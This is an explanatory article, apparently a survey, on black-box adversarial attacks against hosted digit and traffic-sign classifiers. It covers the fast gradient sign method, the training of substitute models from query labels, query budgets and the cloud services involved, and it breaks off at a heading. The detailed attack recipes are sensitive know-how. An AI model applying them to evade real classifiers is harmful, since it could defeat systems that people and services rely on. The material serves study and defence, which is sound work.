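# Black-box attacks on cloud-hosted digit and traffic-sign recognition models

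## How a hosted image classifier works and why its weights are kept secret

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or several dozen road signs. Cloud companies rent out classifiers as hosted models, which run on the company's servers. A customer sends a picture to the model over the internet and receives an answer, and one such exchange is called a query. The model's weights, the numbers that determine its answer, stay on the servers.

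The security literature usually calls an attack on a hosted model a black-box attack when the attacker has a customer's access or less. The attacker may want to make the model err, copy it, reconstruct its weights or find out what data it was trained on. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used handwritten digits to fool a neural network on a company's servers. They ran a second trial, with traffic signs, against a network on their own machine. They had trained the hosted model through their own account, so neither trial affected a system that anyone else relied on.

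### From pixels to an answer

The digits in that study came from MNIST, a public set of 70,000 grey images, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. American Census Bureau employees and high-school students wrote the digits by hand. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, and each pixel is a number between 0 (black) and 1 (white), so an image can be written row by row as a list of 784 numbers.

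The simplest classifier for such a list of 784 pixel values is linear. It has one weight per pixel for each class. To score the class "7", the program multiplies each pixel value by its weight for "7", adds up the products and adds a constant. Ten classes therefore require 7,840 weights and ten constants. The program chooses the class with the highest score. A formula called the softmax then turns the ten scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Many services report these numbers as confidence values, but predictions with a confidence of 0.9 are not guaranteed to be right nine times in ten.

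A deep neural network computes weighted sums in successive layers. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's outputs by weights, adds them up, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. Papernot and colleagues write the network as a nested function, F(x) = f_n(θ_n, f_{n−1}(θ_{n−1}, … f_1(θ_1, x))), where θ_i stands for the weights of layer i. Networks of the size they trained have more than 100,000 weights.

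A training program sets the network's weights. It runs labelled images through the network, measures the error with a cost function, and works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small increase in each weight would change the cost. It then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the cost, and repeats the process many times. After training, the weights stay fixed.

The list of those sensitivities is a gradient. An attacker wants the gradient with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. The same backward calculation can produce it as 784 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel brightens. This is easy for a linear model, because the sensitivity of a score to a pixel is just that pixel's weight. In a deep network, the gradient changes from image to image, and calculating it exactly requires all the weights because the calculation runs back through every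 layer.

The usual public dataset for traffic signs is GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. It has 39,209 colour photographs for training and 12,630 for testing, covering 43 kinds of sign. The photographs vary in size. Papernot and colleagues resized them to 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so each image became 3,072 numbers.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it but a person still reads it correctly. *SoK* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023), a review of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, gives the usual definitions. Let x be the image, c(x) its true class, δ the alteration and f(x + δ) the model's output for the altered image. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class (f(x + δ) ≠ c(x)). A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a class ŷ that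 the attacker chose in advance (f(x + δ) = ŷ). For example, the attacker might want a stop sign classified as a yield sign.

In both cases, δ can change no pixel by more than ε, the perturbation size. On MNIST, ε = 0.1 lets every pixel move a tenth of the way from black to white. This limit is a crude proxy for whether a person can still read the image. At ε = 0.5, an attacker could set every pixel to the same mid-grey and erase the digit. Papernot and colleagues divided their traffic-sign images by the standard deviation before attacking them, so an ε of 0.3 on their signs is a different amount of visible change from 0.3 on their digits.

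Definitions of a successful attack differ slightly. Papernot and colleagues compare the model's answer on the altered image with its answer on the original, while Suya and colleagues compare it with the true label. The two definitions agree whenever the model classified the original image correctly. If the model had already misread the original, Suya and colleagues' definition counts a success before the attacker changes anything.

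Why should a small change to each pixel matter at all? Take a linear model with a single score that separates 7s from 3s, positive for a 7 and negative for a 3, and suppose its 784 weights have a mean absolute value of 0.05. The attacker starts from a 7 and moves every pixel by 0.1 in the worst direction: darker where the weight is positive, brighter where it is negative. Each pixel lowers the score by 0.1 times the size of its weight, and the total is

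784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92.

If the original score was 2, the standard conversion 1/(1 + e^−score) gives 88% confidence that the image is a 7. The new score of −1.92 gives 13%.

An attacker who doesn't know the weights might move each pixel up or down by 0.1 at random, but most of the contributions to the score would then cancel. If every weight has a magnitude of 0.05, the typical shift in the score is √784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.14. An attacker who knows only whether each of the 784 weights is positive or negative can shift the score 28 times as far with the same visible amount of change.

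The figure of 3.92 is an upper bound because pixel values in a valid image must stay between 0 and 1. Most of an MNIST image is black background, and a black pixel cannot be darkened, even where that is the change required by the weights.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general rule behind this arithmetic. With n inputs and a mean absolute weight of m, the score can move by εmn. The per-pixel limit ε does not depend on how many pixels there are, but the total effect grows with n. A 3,072-number traffic sign would allow a shift of 15.36 at the same ε and the same mean weight. For networks they proposed the fast gradient sign method, which replaces the signs of the weights with the signs of the gradient:

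δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where J is the cost, y the correct label and θ the model's weights. They tested it on MNIST with full access to the models. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% errors made 99% errors at ε = 0.25. A deep network of a type known as maxout, sorting all ten digits, got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The size of 0.25 sounds large, but MNIST pixels are close to pure ink or no ink, and people read such images without difficulty.

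Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models has not held up well. A common type of network computes a function made of linear pieces joined at creases. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version lie on different pieces, with significantly more creases in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The sum above is therefore exact for a linear model but only a rough intuition for a deep one, although the method still fools deep networks, whatever the reason.

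### What the attacker gets to see

Those experiments all relied on having θ. The table uses a picture of a 7 and invented scores to show what an attacker has at each level of access.

| Access | What the attacker has |
| --- | --- |
| Full access to the weights | Every score and the exact gradient, for any image, on the attacker's own computer |
| Score access | 7: 0.91, 1: 0.05, 9: 0.02, and so on |
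| Label-only access | 7 |
| No queries | No answer at all before the final image goes in |

Suya and colleagues distinguish services that return a confidence value for every class from those that return only the few highest. Google's Cloud Vision, a general image-labelling service, draws on tens of thousands of labels, so a full list would be of little use to an honest customer. A model that recognises ten digits or 43 traffic signs has few enough classes for a service to return a value for each.

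An attacker who sees only labels gets much less information than one who sees confidence scores. A score changes slightly when a pixel changes slightly, so it gives some information about the slope. The label stays the same until the image crosses the boundary between two classes. An attacker without queries gets neither scores nor labels. Suya and colleagues consider an attacker whose input reaches the model through a third party and who never sees a response.

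The names for these levels of access are inconsistent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls full knowledge of the system white-box, query access black-box, and cases in between, such as knowing the network's layout but not its weights, gray-box. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) likewise counts both score and label access as black-box. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), however, classes attacks that query the target as gray-box and reserves black-box for attacks that work through another model without learning anything from the target. The term "black-box attack" is therefore ambiguous unless the level of access is stated.

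The attacker's data also affects how difficult the attack is. MNIST and GTSRB are public, so an attacker in an experiment can have images from the same source as the hidden model's training set, or even the training images themselves. Suya and colleagues consider the case where the attacker's data and the training set don't overlap, which is the closest to real commercial services. A model with secret weights but public training data is an easier target than one a company trained on images nobody else has.

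### The argument for secrecy

Providers and model owners have several reasons to keep weights secret. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) list commercial value, sensitive training data and use in security, and describe an "inherent assumption of secrecy" in all these settings. An owner who charges per query loses income once a customer has a copy of the model, and someone who knows how a spam or fraud detector works can often evade it. The security reason also applies to a digit reader wherever somebody gains from a wrong answer.

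Spelled out for adversarial examples, the assumption becomes an argument:

1. An efficient attack needs the model's gradient.
2. The gradient needs the weights.
3. An outsider cannot obtain the weights.
4. So the model is safe.

The argument for keeping the weights secret is reasonable. The factor of 28 in the worked example supports its premise about gradients, since random noise of the same size has very little effect. Papernot and colleagues themselves accept that the standard attacks of their day cannot run directly on a hosted network, because computing its gradient requires its architecture and parameters. An outsider also cannot replace the weights with a complete list of the model's answers, because even if pixels could only be black or white, there would be 2^784 possible images, roughly 10^236.

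Each family of attacks avoids relying on a particular premise behind keeping the weights secret. Attacks through a substitute model don't need the hidden model's own gradient. The attacker computes the gradient of a different model, which they fully control, and relies on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Papernot and colleagues trained their substitute on the target's labels in 2016; other attackers use a ready-made model and send no queries at all. Some search methods don't need any gradient, because they try out changes and keep those that help.

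Other query attacks still need a gradient, but they estimate it without the weights by altering inputs and observing how the model's answers change. Some attacks recover the weights themselves, despite the assumption that outsiders cannot obtain them. Tramèr and colleagues showed that an attacker who can see a linear model's scores can do this by solving equations.

The premise about gradients also depends on the word "efficient", because a patient attacker can search blindly without them. Even with that word, the premises support only the conclusion that an attack would take many queries. Whether that makes the model safe depends on how many queries the attacker can make and how many the provider will tolerate.

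### Four aims

Even a sound version of the argument would cover only one possible attacker goal, changing the model's answer. NIST calls this evasion and classes it as an integrity violation. The natural measure is the share of altered images that the model misclassifies at a stated ε and number of queries.

Copying a model's behaviour is a separate aim from matching its accuracy. It is measured by fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy and the original agree, including those the original gets wrong. A copy can be more accurate than the original and still have poor fidelity. Fidelity also depends on which inputs are tested. Tramèr and colleagues measure disagreement both on ordinary test data and on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole range of possible values. For digit images, the uniform draws look like television static, and a copy can match the original on real digits but differ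 from it on these static images.

Recovering the weights requires more than copying the model's behaviour. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, reorders the weights but leaves the network's answers unchanged, so behaviour alone can't fully determine the weights. An attack therefore succeeds if it recovers them up to such reorderings. The literature often uses "model extraction" for both copying and weight recovery, which makes some claims of theft sound more serious than they are. Someone who recovers the weights also has the copy and the gradient, and NIST notes that preventing extraction can weaken later attacks that depend on knowing the weights.

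Finally, an attacker may want to learn whether a particular record was in the training data (membership inference), what share of the data had some property, or what a typical example looked like. None of this requires the model to make a mistake. Anyone can download the MNIST images, so they hold no secrets, and experimenters use them as a stand-in for handwriting that its owner would rather keep private.

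## The digit and traffic-sign services, past and present

Papernot and colleagues attacked digit models on MetaMind, Amazon Machine Learning and the Google Prediction API. All three were training platforms, where a customer uploaded labelled images and the provider trained a model on them and hosted it. Microsoft's Azure ML works the same way. Google (2012) promoted the Prediction API to developers who wanted to train their own models for jobs such as spam detection and message routing.

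Customers of a ready-made vision service share a model that the provider has already trained. The best-known examples of these services are Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition and Azure AI Vision. Customers can now also send a picture to a general multimodal model, which accepts images with written instructions and replies in text.

The type of service affects who can query the model and who has its training data and weights. If a bank builds a cheque reader on a training platform, the bank knows the training images and the provider holds the weights. An outsider would normally have to go through the bank's app, which might show less than the platform returns or allow fewer attempts. With a ready-made service, anyone who opens an account can query the model directly, but only the provider knows the training data.

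### Whose models the researchers attacked

In the main studies of hosted digit and sign models, the researchers trained the models they attacked. Papernot and colleagues' trial with traffic signs was local, so it provides no evidence about any cloud provider. In *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained a digit classifier and a sign classifier on each of two cloud platforms, Amazon's and Microsoft's, and attacked them with images prepared on a substitute model.

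| Study | Images | Where the researchers trained the target | Platform in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papernot and colleagues | Digits | MetaMind | Closed in 2016 |
| Papernot and colleagues | Digits | Amazon Machine Learning | Closed to new users |
| Papernot and colleagues | Digits | Google Prediction API | Closed in 2018 |
| Papernot and colleagues | Traffic signs | Their own machine | Not a cloud service |
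| Hosseini and colleagues | Digits and traffic signs | Amazon Machine Learning | Closed to new users |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Digits and traffic signs | Azure ML | Original version closed in 2024 |

No published attack appears to have targeted a digit or traffic-sign model that a vendor trained and sold ready-made. It is misleading to say that researchers fooled "Amazon's digit recogniser", because they supplied the digits and used Amazon's software and servers to train the model.

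These experiments were partly realistic, since the model weights were on a company's servers and the researchers used only the answers the models returned. But the training data was public, and the models had no separate owner who might have noticed odd traffic on the account.

The hosted sign models were also poor. Hosseini and colleagues report that Amazon's platform produced models with 92.00% accuracy on MNIST and 72.81% on GTSRB, while Microsoft's reached 97.73% and 85.76%. Their own deep networks reached 99.35% and 97.77%. Even on unaltered images, the Amazon model misclassified more than one sign in four, and the Microsoft model about one in seven.

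The platforms' training methods are a more likely cause of the errors than the images. The researchers had shrunk the signs to 28 by 28 pixels and discarded the colour, but their own network misread only about one in 45 of the same reduced images. Amazon's 92% accuracy on digits is roughly what a plain linear classifier achieves on MNIST. A company would be unlikely to sell a sign reader that fails this often, so the results are weak evidence about a carefully built hosted sign model.

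### What happened to the platforms

MetaMind closed within months of the attack on it. Fortune reported in April 2016 that Salesforce had bought the company and that the service would end on 4 May for free users and 4 June for monthly subscribers. MetaMind's cofounder Richard Socher, quoted by VentureBeat, said the company would delete the data it stored for both groups after 11 April. The digit model that Papernot and colleagues attacked was presumably deleted too.

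Google shut down the Prediction API on 30 April 2018 and directed its users to Cloud Machine Learning Engine, which it later renamed AI Platform. Google Cloud lists 7 April 2025 as the shutdown date for AI Platform's prediction service, after which Google deleted the models on it. The current platform is Vertex AI, which also took over the functions of AutoML Vision, a tool for training image classifiers. The original version of AutoML Vision closed on 31 July 2024.

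Hosseini and colleagues describe their Microsoft target only as the "Azure ML platform". In 2017 this was probably the product now known as Machine Learning Studio (classic). According to Microsoft's *Machine Learning Studio (classic)*, customers could no longer create anything new on it from 1 December 2021, and the company retired it on 31 August 2024. Microsoft tells users to move to the newer Azure Machine Learning.

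Unlike the other services, Amazon Machine Learning appears to be open only to existing users. *What is Amazon Machine Learning?*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, states that AWS no longer updates the service or accepts new users, but keeps the documentation up for existing ones. The service is also missing from AWS's *Services in Full Shutdown*, a list of products that AWS has removed completely. Somebody with an old account might therefore still be able to rerun the Amazon experiments. Anyone else would have to train a new model on a successor such as Amazon SageMaker AI, and a different attack success rate there could come from the new training software as easily as from better security.

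### What a customer can buy in late 2026

Training platforms are still the obvious choice for traffic signs. SageMaker AI, Vertex AI and Azure Machine Learning serve developers of many kinds of model, while Amazon's Rekognition Custom Labels and Microsoft's Custom Vision are simpler tools made for images. A Custom Vision customer uploads pictures, labels them and gets a trained model. Microsoft's *What is Custom Vision?* suggests starting with about 50 images per label, which would be 500 for the ten digits and 2,150 for the 43 signs of GTSRB. It also warns that the service works poorly when the differences between images are subtle.

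Customers can export a Custom Vision model and run it offline. The model's weights are secret while it stays in the cloud, but an exported model stores its weights on the device that runs it. An attacker who gets hold of that device may be able to read them.

Microsoft is retiring Custom Vision as well. It will support existing customers until 25 September 2028 and recommends Azure Machine Learning or generative models as replacements.

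Microsoft says it will retire the ready-made Image Analysis service in Azure AI Vision on the same date, 25 September 2028, and calls to it will fail after that. It recommends Document Intelligence for reading text in images. For customised vision tasks, it suggests either OpenAI's multimodal GPT models, which it hosts, or Content Understanding, a managed service built on generative models. Its migration guide has separate advice for text and faces but none for road signs.

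The future of Microsoft's older text reader, the Read API, which a customer might use for handwritten numbers, is less clear. A Microsoft moderator, replying in January to CoreyK-2554's question *Is Azure Computer Vision v3.2 READ API being retired in 2028?* (2026), wrote that the Read API had no separate retirement date but that customers should regard it as a legacy product. This forum answer carries less weight than a formal notice.

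Amazon's ready-made service looks more likely to remain available. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*, only two features, streaming video and bulk image analysis, close to new customers from 30 April 2026. Rekognition as a whole does not appear in AWS's *Services in Sunset*, which lists products with a closing date and includes announcements up to 29 September 2026. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Image* describes a general service that detects objects, scenes and faces and reads text in pictures. It would therefore return a handwritten 7 as a character in a piece of text, whereas an MNIST classifier would choose among the ten digits.

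Microsoft and Google are both steering some customers from specialised classifiers towards multimodal models. Google Cloud has ended AutoML training for text classification and video, and offers its Gemini models instead. With a multimodal model, the customer writes the list of possible answers into the instructions. The model may still give an answer outside the list, and any confidence it reports is generated text that might not match its internal probabilities. Attack results for a ten-class digit network can't be assumed to apply to such a system without a new test.

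### A test on parking signs

The closest thing to an evaluation of current cloud services on road signs is a 2025 comparison of Amazon's and Microsoft's tools on parking signs in Melbourne. It measured how well the services read 1,225 images of signs, some partly hidden by trees or photographed in bad light, and did not include any attacks.

They trained models for four tasks with Rekognition Custom Labels and Custom Vision and scored them by F1. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's detections that are right) with recall (the share of real items the model finds), and its maximum is 1.

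| Task | Amazon | Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognising elements such as "bus zone" | 0.991 | 0.848 |
| Telling which way an arrow points | 0.444 | 0.941 |
| Finding each separate panel on a sign | 1.000 | 0.523 |
| Judging whether the photo shows the whole sign | 0.933 | 0.976 |

The gap on panels is partly an artefact of the confidence threshold, which a detection must pass to count. Amazon's software set the threshold to the value that gave Amazon's model the best F1 on the test images, and the researchers then applied it to Microsoft's model. At 94% confidence, everything the Microsoft model marked as a panel was one, but it found only 35.4% of the panels. A lower threshold might have produced a much better score, and the researchers acknowledge that their procedure could favour Amazon. The test sets were also small, with 33 images for panels and 48 for arrows.

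Amazon's trouble with arrows came from confusing left and right, since it did about as well as Microsoft on double-headed ones. The score could reportedly be raised to 1.000 by having the model mark the arrow and its head separately and then calculating the direction from their positions.

The researchers used the vendors' ready-made text readers on the signs, without any custom training. Out of 51 images, Amazon's reader missed text in three and Microsoft's in 14. Microsoft's once reduced "7 AM–4 PM" to "7 to 4". Amazon's put words in the wrong order in 16 images and Microsoft's in 15, and Amazon's sometimes read the no-standing symbol as the letter S. The researchers conclude that both platforms are close to ready for live use, which seems generous because a missing "PM" changes when a driver may park.

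Traffic Technology Today reported in 2018 that Mapillary, a Swedish company that collects street photographs, was helping American cities keep track of their parking signs by using its own model to find the signs and Amazon Rekognition's text reader to read them. An attacker could target either stage, but the kind of attack used on digit classifiers would mainly affect Mapillary's model. This arrangement suits parking signs because a city can wait for the results. Cars have to read speed limits as they approach them, so the systems they use are a separate case.

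### Answers and speed limits

Services also differ in how much an attacker learns from each query. Rekognition's general labelling function returns each label's name, confidence value and broader categories. By default, AWS leaves out labels with a confidence below 55% and returns no more than 1,000. Customers can change the confidence threshold, so an attacker with an account could lower it and watch a weaker label gain confidence as the image changes. In the parking-sign test, the custom models from both vendors also returned confidence values.

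Image size is another obstacle, because Azure Vision requires pictures larger than 50 by 50 pixels. It would reject MNIST digits at their original 28 by 28, as well as the 32 by 32 signs that Papernot and colleagues used. Doubling the width and height would make both large enough, but any resizing the service does afterwards may blur the attacker's changes. Experiments on small images sent straight to a network don't measure that effect.

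Providers also limit how fast a customer can send queries. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) reports the limits for face services. Microsoft's Azure Face allowed 20 queries a minute on its free tier and 10 a second by default for paying customers. Amazon Rekognition allowed 25 to 100 a second for image functions such as face detection, depending on the region. Limits for text or custom sign models may differ.

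Kaznacheev and colleagues call such limits tight and use them to argue for attacks that need few queries. Their own attack, a printed patch for the forehead, took about 10,000 queries to a face-recognition model. That many queries would take a little over eight hours on Azure Face's free tier. A paying customer would need about 17 minutes on Azure Face and at most seven minutes on Rekognition. The limits are therefore an inconvenience to free users and hardly slow down paying ones, unless an attack needs millions of queries. At 10 queries a second, each million takes about 28 hours.

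## Training a substitute model from the labels alone

An attacker who sees only labels cannot directly measure the slope of a hosted model's scores. In the attack by Papernot and colleagues, the attacker instead sends images to the hosted model, records the label for each, and trains a substitute model on the labelled images. The attacker then makes adversarial examples using the substitute and relies on transfer to fool the hosted model.

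Earlier attackers also used substitute models, but they trained these on large labelled datasets of their own. A hosted model may have been trained on tens of thousands of labelled images, and few outsiders can collect that many. In this attack, the attacker needs only about a hundred images to start with and gets all the labels from the hosted model.

### The attack step by step

The attacker first collects a small set of images, S₀, of the kind the hosted model normally receives. For a digit reader, ten examples of each digit are enough. The attacker also picks a layout for the substitute. A convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture, is the usual choice for images. The attacker then repeats a loop:

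1. Send every image that has no label yet to the hosted model and record its answer.
2. Train the substitute from scratch on all the labelled images.
3. Use the substitute to make one new image from each image in the set, and add the new images to the set.

The new images in step 3 have to be chosen with some care. Papernot and colleagues tried picking points with random noise, and the resulting substitutes failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like the images the hosted model was built for. They replaced it with a rule they call Jacobian-based dataset augmentation:

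S_{ρ+1} = { x + λ · sign(J_F(x)[O(x)]) : x ∈ S_ρ } ∪ S_ρ

Here ρ counts the rounds, F is the substitute, and O(x) is the label the hosted model gave to image x. J_F(x) is the substitute's Jacobian, a matrix with one row per class and one column per pixel (10 by 784 for MNIST). Each entry is the rate at which the substitute's output for that class changes as that pixel brightens. The square brackets select the row for the label O(x). The sign function keeps only whether each entry in that row is positive, negative or zero, λ sets how much each pixel's brightness changes, and ∪ keeps the old images in the set.

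Suppose the hosted model labelled an image "7". The attacker takes the row for "7" in the substitute's Jacobian, which gives the slope of that output with respect to each pixel. The attacker then adds λ to each pixel with a positive slope and subtracts λ from each pixel with a negative slope, regardless of the slope's size. With λ = 0.1, the value Papernot and colleagues used, a pixel at 0.4 with a slope of −0.02 moves to 0.3, and a pixel at 0.4 with a slope of +0.5 moves to 0.5. Pixel values are clipped to between 0 and 1.

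The rule for generating new images assumes that the substitute needs more labels along the directions in which its output changes fastest. The hosted model's label for each new image either matches the substitute's prediction or gives the substitute an error to correct in the next round. The attacker wants the substitute's class boundaries to resemble the hosted model's and does not need it to read digits accurately.

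Once the loop ends, the attacker makes the adversarial examples with the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ c(F, x, y))

Goodfellow and colleagues applied this formula to the model under attack, but here F is the substitute and c is its cost.

The two formulas are closely related. With the usual cost, c = −log F_y(x), where F_y is the substitute's output for class y, the gradient is

∇ₓ c = −∇ₓ F_y(x) / F_y(x).

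Because F_y is positive, each sign in this gradient is the opposite of the corresponding sign in the Jacobian row for y. If the hosted model's label is correct, the augmentation step therefore moves an image in the direction that makes the substitute more confident in that label, while the attack step moves it in the opposite direction and makes the substitute less confident.

This may be part of the reason why a small refinement helped. Papernot and colleagues reversed the step at regular intervals:

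λ_ρ = λ · (−1)^⌊ρ/τ⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 3, the step is positive for three rounds, negative for the next three, and so on. The negative steps produce images in the direction of the later attack. Papernot and colleagues offer a different explanation. After a few steps the same way, many pixels would leave the valid range and have to be cut back to it, so further steps teach the substitute little.

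In a test against a local deep network, the plain method produced a substitute with 78.01% fidelity on MNIST's test images after nine rounds. Adding the alternating step raised fidelity to 89.28%.

### Counting the queries

Each round doubles the set of images. The attacker keeps the old labels, so only the new images need a query. Starting from n images, the attacker makes n × 2^ρ queries in total over ρ rounds. With 100 starting images, that is 100 × 2³ = 800 queries after three rounds, 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400 after six, and 102,400 after ten.

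To stop the doubling, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, added reservoir sampling, which draws a fixed number of items at random from a list. The attacker runs the first σ rounds normally. After that, each round makes new images from only κ randomly chosen images in the set, whatever the set's size.

The procedure starts by putting the first κ images of the list into κ slots. For each later image, at position i, it draws a random whole number between 1 and i. If the number is κ or less, the image replaces the one in that slot. At the end of a list of N images, every image has had the same chance, κ/N, of ending up in a slot. (Both papers print the chance as 1/N, which is the probability for one particular slot.) The total number of queries becomes

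n · 2^σ + κ · (ρ − σ).

With n = 100, σ = 3 and κ = 400, six rounds take 800 + 400 × 3 = 2,000 queries instead of 6,400, and ten rounds take 3,600 instead of 102,400.

Reservoir sampling reduces the number of queries, but the substitute matches the target less closely. Against the same local deep network, the alternating step with reservoir sampling reached 82.90% agreement, compared with 89.28% without the sampling. The sampled version still did better than the plain method, which used about 28 times as many queries over ten rounds.

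These are small numbers of queries for a commercial service. At the 20 queries a minute that Microsoft's Azure Face allowed on its free tier, 800 queries take 40 minutes and 6,400 take a little over five hours. At a paying customer's 10 a second, 6,400 take about 11 minutes. The attacker needs these queries only once, to train the substitute. After that, the attacker can use it to turn any number of images into adversarial examples without another query, but won't know which of them work until they reach the hosted model.

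### The digit model on MetaMind

Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST training images to MetaMind, which took 36 hours to train a deep network on them. The company reported an accuracy of 94.97% on the 10% of images it had held back from training. The service returned only a label for each query, which matched the attack's assumption of label-only access.

The researchers ran the attack from two starting sets. One had 150 images from MNIST's test set. The hosted model had not been trained on these images, but they came from the same source as its training data, which could have made the attack easier. The other set had 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad and converted to MNIST's format.

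The table gives each substitute's accuracy on MNIST test images after each round. The query counts follow from the doubling rule. Papernot and colleagues mention only 6,400, which fits the trackpad set.

| Rounds | Queries, MNIST start | Accuracy | Queries, trackpad start | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 150 | 24.86% | 100 | 18.70% |
| 1 | 300 | 41.37% | 200 | 19.89% |
| 2 | 600 | 65.38% | 400 | 29.79% |
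| 3 | 1,200 | 74.86% | 800 | 36.87% |
| 4 | 2,400 | 80.36% | 1,600 | 40.64% |
| 5 | 4,800 | 79.18% | 3,200 | 56.95% |
| 6 | 9,600 | 81.20% | 6,400 | 67.00% |

The researchers then altered all 10,000 MNIST test images with ε = 0.3 and sent them to MetaMind. The hosted model misclassified 84.24% of the examples made using the first substitute and 78.72% of those made using the trackpad substitute. It would have misclassified about 5% of the images without any attack, so the alterations account for most of the errors.

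The trackpad result is more informative because it shows that the attacker didn't need any MNIST images to train a useful substitute. However, the digits the attacker altered still came from MNIST, so the experiment doesn't show how well the attack works on other handwriting.

### The digit models on Amazon and Google

The attacks on Amazon Machine Learning and the Google Prediction API started from 100 MNIST test images. Amazon's service also returned confidence values, but the researchers used only the labels. They trained a deep network and a logistic regression as substitutes for each target. Logistic regression is a linear classifier followed by a softmax, and it trains much faster than a deep network. All the attacks again used ε = 0.3 on 10,000 test images, and the table gives the share that the hosted model misclassified.

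| Queries | Amazon, deep substitute | Amazon, logistic substitute | Google, deep substitute | Google, logistic substitute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The best-known misclassification rates, 96.19% for Amazon and 88.94% for Google, come from the attack with the fewest queries, 800, and a logistic regression substitute. With that substitute, more queries made little difference on Amazon, where it was already close to its limit. On Google, the refined method with 2,000 queries did better than the plain one with 6,400 when the substitute was a logistic regression, but worse when it was a deep network. Each setting has only one figure, with no measure of how much it varies between runs, so differences of a few points don't mean much.

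Amazon's model was easy to attack. It classified 92.17% of unaltered digits correctly, and Papernot and colleagues learned from Amazon's documentation that it used logistic regression. The attacker's logistic substitute therefore had the same form as the hidden model and the same weakness, because a given change of pixels affects a linear model in the same way for every image.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow split MNIST's training data into five parts and trained separate models on each. Logistic regressions were easier to fool than deep networks. More than 94% of the adversarial examples made for one logistic regression fooled another, while the lowest rate between deep networks was 49%.

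Google never disclosed what kind of model it had trained. The model's accuracy was 92%, about the same as Amazon's, so it could also have been a linear model. Of the three hosted models, only MetaMind's is known to have been a deep network.

### The traffic-sign model

For traffic signs, Papernot and colleagues used 35,000 GTSRB images to train the target on their own machine. They trained three substitutes, two of which shared a layout, all starting from images in GTSRB's test set. Two started from 1,000 images and reached 71.42% accuracy after six rounds. The third started from 500 and reached 60.12%.

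At ε = 0.3, the target misclassified between 64.24% and 69.03% of the examples, depending on the substitute. The substitutes misclassified at least 98.98% of them, so roughly a third of the examples did not transfer to the target. Papernot and colleagues don't report the target's accuracy on unaltered signs, which makes it impossible to tell how many of its errors the attack caused.

The attack on signs also took far more labels than the one on digits. If the set doubled in each of the six rounds, as it did for digits, the larger starting set required 64,000 queries and the smaller one 32,000. The larger figure is well above the 35,000 images that the target was trained on. The 800 queries that were enough for Amazon's digit model are therefore a poor estimate of how many an attack on signs needs, at least without reservoir sampling.

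At values of ε below 0.3, adversarial examples transferred better on signs than on digits. Papernot and colleagues think this is probably because sign images have more input values (3,072 instead of 784). That is plausible, but the comparison isn't fair, because they had divided the sign images by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation was a quarter of the full brightness range, for example, an ε of 0.3 changed each colour value by only 7.5% of that range. The signs may then have needed a much smaller visible change than the digits. The two attacks can't be properly compared without the actual standard deviation.

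### Why a poor substitute is good enough

MNIST is an easy dataset, and 67% accuracy on it is bad. The fast gradient sign method doesn't use the substitute's answers, however, only the signs of its gradient. In the earlier example of a linear model with 784 weights, an attacker who had every sign right could shift the score by 3.92. If only a share p of the signs is right, the wrong ones cancel some of the others, and the shift is

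(2p − 1) × 3.92.

Guessing the signs gives p = 0.5 and an average shift of zero. With three in four signs correct, the shift is 1.96, which is half the maximum and far more than random noise achieves. A larger ε can make up the difference. Deep networks aren't linear, but Papernot and colleagues found that the gradient signs of their substitutes and of a local target agreed more often than they would by chance, mainly at pixels near the centre of the image, where the digit is.

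A substitute's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. On MetaMind, the trackpad substitute was 14 points less accurate than the other, but its examples transferred only 5.5 points less often. The least accurate traffic-sign substitute produced examples that transferred at least as well as the others'.

The substitute's layout matters more than Papernot and colleagues suggest when they describe its effect on transfer as limited. They tried nine layouts against a digit network on their own machine, and at ε = 0.4 the transfer rates ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%. The best rate came from a substitute with the same layout as the target, which a real attacker could match only by luck. The three worst came from networks without convolutional layers. The gap narrowed at higher values of ε, where the other eight layouts levelled off between 72.24% and 80.21%. An attacker who picks a standard image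 network will probably do reasonably well.

Some kinds of model don't work as substitutes. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow tried support vector machines, an older type of classifier that separates classes by the widest possible gap. These matched only about 12% of a deep network's labels, barely better than guessing among ten digits.

### How visible the changes are

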